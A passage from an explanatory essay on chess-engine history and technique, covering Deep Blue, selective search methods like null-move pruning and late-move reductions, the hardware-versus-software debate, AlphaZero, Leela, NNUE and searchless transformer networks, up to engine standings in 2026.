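People could still exploit the weaknesses of these machines. In 1984 David Levy, an International Master, won all four games he played against Cray Blitz, although Hsu considered the two about equal in strength. Levy knew what computers typically did badly and steered the games toward it. Hsu thought Cray Blitz had serious gaps in its chess knowledge, so winning tournaments against other computers was not enough to show that a program could handle a well-prepared person. Five years later, Levy lost all four games of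 a match against Deep Thought.

Deep Thought grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon. Hsu had found a way to put a move generator based on Belle's onto a single chip, and he and Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk built a machine called ChipTest around it. They took parts from other projects, worth no more than about $1,000 in all. In 1987 ChipTest won every game at the North American championship. The speeds of these machines and their successors rose quickly:

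| Machine | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cray Blitz | 100,000 | World computer champion, 1986 |
| Hitech | 120,000 | North American computer champion, 1985 |
| ChipTest | 400,000 to 500,000 | North American computer champion, 1987 |
| Deep Thought | 750,000 | Tied for first with a grandmaster at Long Beach, 1988 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | About 100 million | Lost to Garry Kasparov, 4–2 |
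| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 200 million | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

At Long Beach, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50 percent in ten tournament games against grandmasters and had a United States rating of 2552. The best players were still well ahead. In 1989 Kasparov, the world champion, easily won two games against an experimental version that searched more than two million positions a second. A few months later, Deep Thought played about 50 good moves against the former champion Anatoly Karpov and then lost a position it should have drawn.

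The team also used data to set the weights in Deep Thought's evaluation function. They collected 900 master games and looked for the values of about 120 parameters that would make the machine's choices best match the masters' moves. At first they changed one parameter at a time and searched every position again to see whether the match improved, but doing this for all the parameters would have taken years. Nowatzyk found a method that took a few days. He assumed that the position after a master's move was usually better than the positions after the rejected moves, and calculated the whole set of weights that best fitted this assumption. Hsu and colleagues judged the result no worse than the hand-tuned functions of Hitech and Cray Blitz, but not yet as good as those of the best commercial machines.

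By this time, few leading programs searched every line to the same depth. ChipTest and Deep Thought searched further wherever they found only one good reply. Hsu and colleagues regarded ChipTest's 1987 victory as the end of pure brute force.

### What Deep Blue had besides speed

Three of the four had joined IBM by 1990, and Hsu and Campbell went on to develop Deep Blue there. In February 1996, Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov and was level with him after four, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone had apparently not been enough. For the rematch, the team revised its chess chip to hold as much chess knowledge as possible and treated speed as secondary.

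The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies and divided the resulting positions among all 30, which searched another four. The chips searched the last four plies and did the quiescence search. Because a game tree grows so fast, the software on the processors handled less than 1 percent of the positions, even though it controlled about two thirds of the depth. The software could therefore use complicated rules to choose which lines to search more deeply without slowing the machine much. Deep Blue searched some forcing lines to about 40 plies, compared with about 12 in its ordinary search.

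So Deep Blue did select among moves, as Shannon had wanted, but mainly to decide which lines to search further after a basic search that covered every move. Extending a line unnecessarily wastes some time, but it does not make the program miss a good move elsewhere.

This kind of selection could be very valuable. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions searched by only two to four, while four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

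Deep Blue also evaluated positions in far more detail than the phrase "brute force" suggests. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. The chips recognized many features of a position, and the team could adjust each feature's weight in software. They did so between games in 1997, which let them respond to weaknesses that Kasparov exposed.

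To save time, a chip first made a rough estimate of a position and calculated the full score only if the estimate was close enough to matter. It could often skip the full calculation because a full-width search includes many terrible moves. Hsu says that in a typical 12-ply search, 60 to 90 percent of positions are off balance by more than a pawn.

Like other strong programs of the time, Deep Blue had an opening book, a stored collection of good early moves, so it did not have to work out well-known openings. Chess masters usually prepared these books. Marsland and Björnsson explain that a good book also steers the program towards open, tactical positions, where calculation helps most. In the endgame, programs could look up the best move in databases that covered positions with five or fewer pieces.

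The 1997 machine still depended on an enormous search, examining close to 40 billion positions for each move. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta needs at least 3.7 billion end positions to search 12 plies with 35 moves in each position. The machine's total, which includes its extensions and quiescence search, was about 11 times that minimum. In Horgan's (1996) interview *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the programmer Joe Hoane said that techniques meant to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably".

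Deep Blue won the rematch on May 11, 1997, when Kasparov resigned the sixth game. It searched about twice as fast as it had in 1996, but if each extra ply multiplies the search time by six, doubling the speed adds less than half a ply. Its improved evaluation function may well have mattered more, but six games are too few to tell, especially since the final score would have been reversed if Kasparov had won the last game.

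## How much progress came from faster machines, and how much from better search?

Deep Blue's brute-force search was already unusual among strong programs when it beat Kasparov. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) report in *Verified Null-Move Pruning* that programs which discarded moves without fully refuting them had won every world computer championship since 1992. They say Deep Blue was probably the last brute-force searcher.

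Selective search came back despite its poor record in the 1970s, this time in programs that started from a full-width search and then cut it down. The new methods were safer because a program ran a short search before dismissing a move, instead of rejecting it without searching. If the short search gave a surprising result, the program searched again.

### Selection that a program can check

The new methods build on minimal-window search, which Marsland (1986) describes in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*. Showing that a move is worse than the best one so far takes less work than finding out how much worse. If the best move so far scores +1, the program checks only whether each other move scores more than +1. Alpha-beta can do this check quickly because nearly every result lets it cut the line short. Most moves fail the check, and the program searches any that pass again to find their scores.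 At full depth, this is as reliable as ordinary alpha-beta. Singular extensions, null-move pruning and late-move reductions run the same kind of check with a shallower search, which takes much less work but can be wrong.

Singular extensions deepen the search where a position depends on a single move, such as the only reply that saves Black from mate. In a typical modern version, the program sets aside the best move from earlier searches and searches the others to about half the normal depth. If none of them scores within a set margin of the best move, the best move is singular, and the program searches it an extra ply. Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a large change in such a move's score changes the score of the position above it by the same amount, so the move deserves a closer look.

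Null-move pruning relies on the fact that having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess. Suppose it is White's turn and White is a rook ahead, which is more than enough for Black to avoid the whole line. The program lets White pass, so that Black moves twice in a row, and searches the result to a reduced depth. If White is still far enough ahead, some real move would presumably do at least as well, so the program stops searching the position without trying any of White's moves. Otherwise it searches them as usual. With ten plies left and the common reduction of two, the test covers seven plies, because the pass itself uses one. At a branching factor of 6, that takes less than half a percent of the work of searching all ten.

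The test gives the wrong answer in zugzwang, a position where every legal move makes things worse and a player would rather pass. Zugzwang is rare in the middlegame but common in endgames with little more than kings and pawns, so programs usually switch the test off there. The shallower search can also miss a slow threat by Black.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu tried to catch both mistakes. When the pass suggests abandoning a position, their program still searches the real moves, one ply less deeply than normal, and uses ordinary null-move pruning further down. If no real move does as well as the pass had promised, the program treats the position as a zugzwang, restores the missing ply and searches again. They compared this with the ordinary method on 138 tactical problems, searching each to ten plies:

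| Depth reduction after the pass | Positions searched | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 11.04 billion | 71 |
| 2 plies | 1.89 billion | 66 |
| 3 plies | 0.86 billion | 65 |
| 3 plies, with verification | 1.45 billion | 71 |

The verified version solved as many problems as the most cautious one with about an eighth of the work. It scored 68.5 out of 100 against the ordinary version with a reduction of two. All the tests used one engine, so the gain may differ in other engines.

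Late-move reductions apply to moves that rank low in the program's ordering. The program searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves unexpectedly beats the best score so far, the program searches it again to full depth. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* page gives a formula that the engine Ethereal uses for quiet moves:

reduction = 0.7844 + ln(depth) × ln(moves played) / 2.4696

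With 12 plies to go, the fourth move loses about two plies and the twentieth nearly four.

Bernstein's program kept seven moves and would never have searched the twentieth. A program with late-move reductions searches that move to about eight plies, and if it is a sacrifice that works within that depth, the program searches it again to full depth. If the sacrifice takes longer to work, the program misses it at first, but iterative deepening makes each new search deeper, including the reduced ones. In Regan's example, a program that halves the depth for late moves may not find a mate until its nominal depth is twice the length of the mate. The reduction therefore delays the discovery, whereas a plausible-move generator with fixed rules discards the same move however long it runs.

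Modern programs still discard some moves outright. *Chess AI* (2021) distinguishes forward pruning, which removes branches, from reductions. Stockfish, a free program that has been at or near the top for more than a decade, uses both. Much of its pruning happens near the end of a line. When a later search goes deeper, the same position is no longer near the end, so the program may examine the moves it skipped.

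These methods have an enormous effect on depth. According to Regan, late-move reductions can bring the effective branching factor down from about 6 to below 2. Deep Blue's speed allowed it about 36 billion positions in three minutes. The depth a program reaches is roughly the logarithm of that number divided by the logarithm of the branching factor:

- With a factor of 6, 36 billion positions reach about 13.6 plies.
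- With a factor of 2, they reach about 35 plies.

Searching 35 plies with a factor of 6 would have taken Deep Blue about 300 billion years. But the two depths are not equivalent. *Chess AI* points out that a reported depth does not mean the engine has considered every variation of that length. A 35-ply search of this kind follows a few lines that far or further and stops much earlier on most others.

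### What the methods are worth

Stockfish's developers have measured the value of each search method by switching it off and playing the weakened program against the normal one. Next Chess Move's *Document Elo impact of various parts of search* describes tests of 60,000 games per feature, in which singular extensions were worth about 60 Elo points and razoring, an older way of giving up on poor positions near the end of a line, was worth 2. Null-move pruning was worth about 40, according to Stockfish code quoted by Robert Pope in *Null move*. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, estimates that pruning at shallow depth was worth about 200.

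These values depend on the rest of the program, so adding them up would not give the total gain. VandeVondele found that the value of one kind of pruning had risen from about 30 points to 50 in a year and a half, and attributed the rise to changes elsewhere in the search. The values also differ between engines. In the forum thread *ELO value of TTSE?*, John Stanback says singular extensions never helped his program Wasp, and Fabio Gobbato reports a gain of 10 to 20 points after many attempts.

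In 2010, programmers had a similar disagreement about the value of late-move reductions. Robert Hyatt, of Cray Blitz, reported in *value of LMR and null-move* that removing them from an early version of Stockfish lowered its rating by about 60 Elo points. Another programmer in the discussion put their value in Hyatt's own program, Crafty, at nearly 200. Ed Schröder thought Hyatt's games were too fast for the extra search depth to have its full effect. In Schröder's slower match, the version with reductions won 37 games, drew 56 and lost 7, a lead of about 108 points. But with only 100 games, the margin of error runs from roughly 65 to 155 points, so his result and Hyatt's may not differ by much.

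### What extra speed buys

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson measured the value of deeper search by playing versions of Belle against each other. The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply version, which implies a gap of about 240 rating points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. Thompson then ran a larger experiment in which versions searching four to nine plies all played one another. Regan sums up the early results as a steady gain of about 200 points per ply, and says that a follow-up with Joe Condon found diminishing returns beyond seven plies. A 20-game series has a margin of error of more than 100 points either way, which is too large to locate such a change precisely.

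At a branching factor of 6, searching one ply deeper takes about 2.6 doublings of speed, so a gain of 200 Elo points per ply works out to about 77 points per doubling. Chess programmers often quote 50 to 70 points per doubling. *Elo versus speed* says this estimate probably comes from a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn.

The people building chess machines disagreed about whether these gains would last. Around 1990, Berliner and his colleagues ran their own self-play experiments and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group expected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan thinks Deep Blue ended up between the two projections. Deep Blue's designers had added a great deal of knowledge as well as speed, so its victory does not show that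 Berliner's group was wrong.

Later programs do show strongly diminishing returns. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, started with Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move, halved that number 12 times, and played each version against the next. Grouping the halvings in fours gives these averages:

| Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
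| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

A figure like 70 points per doubling therefore holds only over part of the range. The individual steps were erratic (one halving lowered the rating by 53 points, the next by 175 and the one after that by 86), but the overall trend is far too large to be noise. The curve flattens at different points for different programs. Hippke cites a similar test of another engine, Houdini 3, whose gain fell below 70 points per doubling only above 4 million positions per move.

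The Stockfish project's data show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a 1 percent increase in speed adds 2.1 points when each side has about ten seconds for the game, but only 1.4 when each has about a minute.

Part of the reason is that chess ratings have a ceiling. Regan argues that if today's best engines can draw some share of their games against any opponent, even a perfect player's rating could be only so much higher than theirs. If they drew one game in ten and lost the rest, the perfect player would score 95 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 rating points. Near the ceiling, a large improvement in search may barely raise an engine's rating.

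### Dividing the credit

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) attributed most of the progress to hardware. They collected the ratings and computing power of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling, and computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. They attributed the other 12 percent to all other factors, including better algorithms.

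The estimate that hardware produced 88 percent of the progress is almost certainly too high. The programs with more computing power were mostly also the later ones, which used better methods. The analysis doesn't measure methods separately, so it attributes to hardware any improvement that arrived at the same time. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing engineering experiments in which more computing power improved results. Those experiments show that speed helps, but they cannot show that it produced that much of the progress.

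Historical rating lists have the same difficulty. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing thousands of games on standard computers, which it replaces from time to time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the top rating for each year from 1984 to 2018 and found steady progress, with no jump as large as ten years' normal gain. The most notable jump equaled about four years' normal gain and came in 2008, when the association introduced a faster computer and a new version of the program Rybka took the lead.

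Two other rating lists also recorded a large jump for Rybka, but they had not changed their computers. The jump on the Swedish list was bigger by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on that list gained at the time. So the new computer probably accounted for about 120 points of the Swedish jump and Rybka for the rest. Most years have no such comparison, and we can't tell from the smooth line how much of the gain came from faster computers and how much from better programs.

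Regan rated programs by the quality of their moves instead of their results, using the chess engine Rybka to evaluate them. He estimated ratings of 2120 for Chess 4.7 in 1978, 2780 for Deep Thought at Long Beach in 1988, 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997 and 2905 for Pocket Fritz, which ran on a phone, in 2009. The margins of error are wide, from 165 points for Pocket Fritz to 490 for Chess 4.7, and the method loses precision above 3000, partly because it measures similarity to Rybka. Even so, a phone with good software seems to have played about as well as Deep Blue. Regan also cites a 2014 match in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on a computer 50 times as fast.

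### Swapping programs and machines

The phone match suggests a more direct way to divide the credit: run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, to imitate slower machines. He estimated that it would have matched Kasparov's rating of 2850 on a 486, a desktop computer from 1994. A year later he moved the date to 1997, after comparing search speeds directly instead of using a general measure of processor speed. Ordinary PC programs reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware. Hippke kept the memory constant, although an old PC would have had much less.

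By his figures, Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2850 with about 100,000 positions per move, roughly 360,000 times fewer than Deep Blue's 36 billion. His ratings come from a computer list, which may not match the human scale. But even if they were about 250 points too high, Stockfish would have needed only about half a million positions per move, or 66,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. The comparison is also rough because it doesn't separate better search from better evaluation, and because the two programs did different amounts of work per position.

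A third source of progress, software that suits faster computers, complicates the comparison between faster computers and better software. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, drew this distinction in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that could separate the three. In one of its two matches, a new engine would play an old engine on the old engine's hardware, to find out how little computing power the new one needed to win. In the other, the old engine would get more and more computing power until it could beat the new engine on modern hardware.

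Suppose the new engine could match the old engine's play with 1 percent of the old hardware's computing power, but the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware's computing power to match the new engine's play. Software would then have improved a hundredfold at the old level of play and ten-thousandfold at the modern level. The difference would come from the new engine's adaptation to faster machines.

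Hippke replied with a quick estimate that software accounted for about 70 percent of recent progress. He first attributed the 70 percent to hardware, but corrected this when Christiano asked. He estimated that Stockfish had gained 700 points in eight years on constant hardware, and that faster computers would have added 375. But he also assumed that computers had become 400 times as fast. At his figure of 70 points per doubling of speed, that would add about 600 points and reduce software's share to 54 percent.

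*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes the experiment he ran next. He first tried Rebel 6, from a series of programs that had won a world championship in 1992, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so the gap was too large to measure this way. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Over the same period, good home processors had become about eight times as fast. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, which makes software's share about 62 percent of the doublings.

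Hippke attributed 50 to 70 percent of the progress in rating points to software. The older version gained 189 points when given eight times the computing power. The newer version was 379 points ahead of it on a list that compares many engines, so hardware would account for half the gain. In the Stockfish project's own tests, which pit its versions against each other, the lead was 631 points, and hardware's share would be 30 percent. Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and he could only assume that longer ones would give similar results. The newer version also evaluated positions with a small neural network, so the software gain was not all from better search.

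Christiano's third factor makes it hard to find a single correct split. Faster machines and better search multiply each other's effect, so hardware's share of the gain depends on which comes first. Suppose a program goes from a million positions per move to 36 billion, and its branching factor falls from 6 to 2. Its depth rises from 7.7 plies to 35.1. The faster machine adds 5.9 plies, or 21 percent of the gain, if it comes before the better search, and 15.1 plies, or 55 percent, if it comes after.

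The null-move experiments show that the savings from selective search grow with depth. At nine plies, a reduction of three searched about a sixth as many positions as a reduction of one. At ten plies, it searched about a thirteenth as many. Slow computers search less deeply, so their programmers had less to gain from the method, and programmers tend to tune their engines for the machines they have. Hippke notes that Stockfish's developers test mostly with very fast games, while the main competitions allow up to 90 minutes, so they have reason to care about performance from a few million positions per move upward. He doubted that anyone was optimizing it for much less than that. Running Stockfish 8 unchanged on a 1990s computer may therefore understate what modern methods could do there. Similarly, a 1990s program run on a modern computer looks worse than a version revised for that computer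 would.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, converted Stockfish's rating gains into equivalent gains in speed to estimate how fast its software improved. They counted every 99 points as a doubling and estimated that the program's efficiency grew by about 55 percent a year. The result depends on which ratings are used. Applying the conversion to the 631-point lead in Stockfish's own tests gives an 80-fold improvement, whereas Hippke measured a 32-fold one.

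They also compared this progress with the amount of testing on Fishtest, the network of computers on which the project tries out proposed changes. In their model, if testing grows 1 percent faster in the long run, efficiency grows about 0.8 percent faster. They warn that the influence may also run the other way, since promising ideas could attract more testing. Fishtest needs a lot of computing power, because measuring a difference of a few points can take tens of thousands of games. Faster machines therefore also improved chess programs by letting programmers find out which of their ideas worked, a contribution that none of these comparisons attributes to hardware.

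## What changed when programs learned which moves to examine?

By 2017, the strongest chess programs cut short most of the lines they looked at, but people still wrote the rules for deciding which ones. That year, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero was a more general version of a program DeepMind had built for Go. It is a Type B program in Shannon's terms, but instead of using a programmer's criteria for promising moves, it started with only the rules of chess and learned which moves to examine by playing against itself.

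Other researchers had already trained parts of chess programs. In the 1990s, NeuroChess used a neural network to evaluate positions and won 13 percent of its games against GnuChess, a free program. DeepChess reached strong grandmaster level in 2016 after training on human games. Both programs kept alpha-beta search controlled by hand-written rules, so training changed only how they scored positions.

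### How AlphaZero decides what to search

AlphaZero's network produces a policy (a probability for each legal move) and a value, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The hand-written search around it, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of positions, adding one with each simulation. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in it. The network scores this position, and the program updates the running average of every move on the path with this score, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

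On the way down, the program prefers moves with a high average score, a high policy probability and few earlier visits. The usual formula picks the move with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average score so far, P is its policy probability, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often the search has tried any move from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1.25 and White has three moves after 100 simulations:

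| Move | Probability (P) | Visits (n) | Average score (Q) | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture | 60% | 70 | +0.10 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| Retreat | 38% | 29 | +0.05 | 0.158 | 0.208 |
| Sacrifice | 2% | 1 | −0.20 | 0.125 | −0.075 |

The program tries the retreat next. The sacrifice scored badly the only time the program tried it, but its bonus keeps growing as N grows. If the averages stay the same, the program tries it again after about 720 simulations, or about a hundredth of a second at AlphaZero's usual speed. Suppose the search reaches one move further this time and the new position scores +0.8. The sacrifice's average rises to +0.3, and the program starts to examine it far more than the other two moves. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

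A plausible-move generator that kept only the two most likely moves would never have found the sacrifice. AlphaZero can still overlook a move if its network assigns that move a low enough probability. If the network had given the sacrifice a probability of 0.01 percent instead of 2 percent, AlphaZero would not have examined it until after about 23 million simulations, which would take more than six minutes.

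Averaging also departs from Shannon's design. Minimax passes a single score up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Averaging over many positions dilutes such errors, and Silver and colleagues suggest this may be why the search works well with a neural network. As the search spends more of its visits on the best replies, the average moves closer to the minimax score.

### How it learned what to select

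AlphaZero's network started with random settings, so its first games were close to random play. It used 800 simulations for each move. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce this error for the positions that had occurred:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result and v is the result the network predicted. If it predicted +0.5 and lost, the first term is 2.25. In the second term, p is the probability the policy gave a move and π is the share of the search's visits that the move received. If the search gave half its visits to a move the policy had rated at 2 percent, that move adds 1.96 to the error. Raising its probability to 50 percent would cut this to 0.35. (The full formula also has a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large.)

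The policy therefore learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search found only after 800 simulations. The next search starts from better suggestions and finds better moves, which the policy learns in turn. Berliner had to correct CAPS-II's selection by hand, but in AlphaZero the search exposes many of the policy's mistakes and training corrects them without anyone having to identify them.

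AlphaZero's chess training lasted nine hours and covered 44 million games. Generating the games took 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, and would have taken one chip about five years. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours. The same algorithm also learned shogi, or Japanese chess, and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program could be both general and strong.

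### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind reported a 100-game match in 2017. In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a longer one under different conditions:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
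| Stockfish's computer | 64 threads, 1 GB for its transposition table | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |

The scores correspond to leads of about 100 and 50 rating points.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions of the first match. Stockfish has rules for spending extra time on critical moves, and a fixed minute per move made them useless. Its transposition table was far too small for 64 threads, and the version was a year old. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. Others pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book.

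The 2018 match addressed most of these objections. Stockfish could manage its own time, and its processors matched those used in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess programs. Draws rose from 72 to 84 percent, but AlphaZero still won clearly. It also won further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

The hardware was harder to match fairly. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips, which Stockfish could not use, and a network evaluation takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's old formula did. Searching a thousand times fewer positions therefore didn't mean doing a thousand times less computation. But AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, so a moderate hardware advantage would not explain the result. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders could not repeat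 the match.

Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's search arguably more humanlike and compared it to Shannon's proposal. It was more selective than Stockfish's search, but it still examined 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million a minute. De Groot's master considered 44 positions. AlphaZero's games did look more human in some ways. In DeepMind's *AlphaZero* (2018), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that traditional engines can drift in positions with no concrete solution to calculate, whereas AlphaZero played with a consistent purpose. It often gave up material early for a long-term advantage.

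### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish's new evaluation

Leela Chess Zero gave outsiders a way to test AlphaZero's method. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the launch of the free program in 2018, and volunteers generated its training games on their own computers. Leela lost the TCEC final to Stockfish 50.5–49.5 in February 2019. It won their next final 53.5–46.5 that May, and another 52.5–47.5 in April 2020. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports its win in that championship's final.

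These results are better evidence than DeepMind's matches because independent organizers ran the events and each team entered its own program. The hardware still differed, because Leela needs graphics processors to run its network quickly, while Stockfish runs on ordinary CPUs.

Stockfish regained the TCEC title in July 2020 with a hand-written evaluation function. A month later, its developers added a small neural network of a type called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs in 2018. Earlier networks had been too slow for alpha-beta, which has to evaluate millions of positions a second. NNUE saves time by reusing most of its calculation from one position to the next.

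The network's first layer adds together columns of numbers, one for each piece and the square it stands on. A game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings, so calculating the total from scratch means adding 30 columns. After a quiet move, the program only subtracts the column for the piece's old square and adds the one for its new square. When a king moves, the program recalculates that side's total from scratch, because the columns also depend on where the king stands. The remaining layers are small enough for an ordinary processor to calculate very quickly.

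The new evaluation was slower than the old formula but scored positions better, and overall it raised Stockfish's rating by roughly 80 to 100 points in the project's own tests. Stockfish had learned how to judge positions, but its search was still alpha-beta, with null-move pruning, late-move reductions and other hand-written rules for choosing which moves to examine.

Search also supplied the training data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the network learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish, which used evaluation rules written by humans. Stockfish's developers later trained their networks on data from Leela, and in 2023 they removed the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta program, now depends partly on knowledge that Leela, its main rival, gained through self-play.

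### Playing without a search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the scores. The largest had 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

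The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Memory cannot explain this, since the network has never seen most of the positions in a new game. But its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings for people and bots may not be on the same scale. People also tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network had trouble finishing games it was winning.

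This trouble came partly from the network's training. Every forced mate counted as a 100 percent chance of winning, so a mate in three scored no better than a mate in five. The network could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and eventually fail to win. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network rated all of them almost certain to win. The network also received no information about earlier positions, so it could not detect when a move would cause a draw by repetition. They added a check for repetition, but it looked only one move ahead. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little help from outside the network, mostly in games that were already won.

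They also tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without search, in a tournament where their own network scored 2299:

| Program | Policy alone | Value of each possible next position | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A search of 400 simulations, which is tiny by engine standards, added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Search made much less difference on puzzles. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4 percent without search, and AlphaZero solved 95.6 percent with 400 simulations. A full game gives a player more chances to make a mistake than a puzzle, which tests only a few moves.

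Better network designs have since improved play without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind Leela, reports that a 240-million-parameter network could recognize fortresses, positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Search programs often misjudge fortresses because the stronger side stays ahead in material no matter how deeply they search.

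Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adapts to the way pieces move. For example, two opposite corners are far apart in a list of squares, but a bishop can connect them in one move. They trained a version with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played with 600 positions of search per move. They rated it on a scale that keeps Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299:

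| Network | Rating | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Chessformer, policy alone | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value of each possible next position | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

The policy version played somewhat better than the older network while using about 1/56 of the computation. The stronger version scores the position after each legal move, so it looks one ply ahead, although Monroe and colleagues count it as searchless. Its rating is about the same as that of AlphaZero with 400 simulations in the earlier tournament, but ratings from separate tournaments are only roughly comparable.

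All these networks learned from the results of searches. Their success shows that training can store much of what a search discovers, so the program doesn't have to repeat the search in each game. It leaves open whether a network could have learned to play this well from data that involved no search.

### Engine standings in late 2026

Chessformer also made the full Leela engine more than 100 points stronger, as measured in games against a version with Leela's older network. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Leela with the new design won one TCEC Cup, beating Stockfish in the final, and two TCEC Swiss tournaments, in which programs play opponents with similar scores. According to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*, Leela drew its match with Stockfish in the second of these and finished a point ahead because Stockfish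 did worse against weaker programs.

Stockfish has nevertheless won every TCEC season since mid-2020. Leela lost six finals between 2022 and 2025, scoring between 41.5 and 48 out of 100 (Blass 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). Stockfish won the 2025 final 57.5–42.5, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points.

Leela did not reach the 2026 final, in which Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE evaluation, so both finalists shared that design. But Leela had scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the preceding division, though over a small number of games, so missing the final does not mean it had fallen far behind.

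The gap looks much wider on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, where Stockfish had 3652 points and Leela 3444 on April 19, 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That 208-point lead predicts a score of about 77 percent for Stockfish, far more than it scored in any of their finals. The rating list and the finals differ in hardware, time limits and opponents, and Leela depends heavily on a powerful graphics processor. Stockfish was still the highest-rated program on ordinary processors in November 2026, at about 3650.

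### Which claims held

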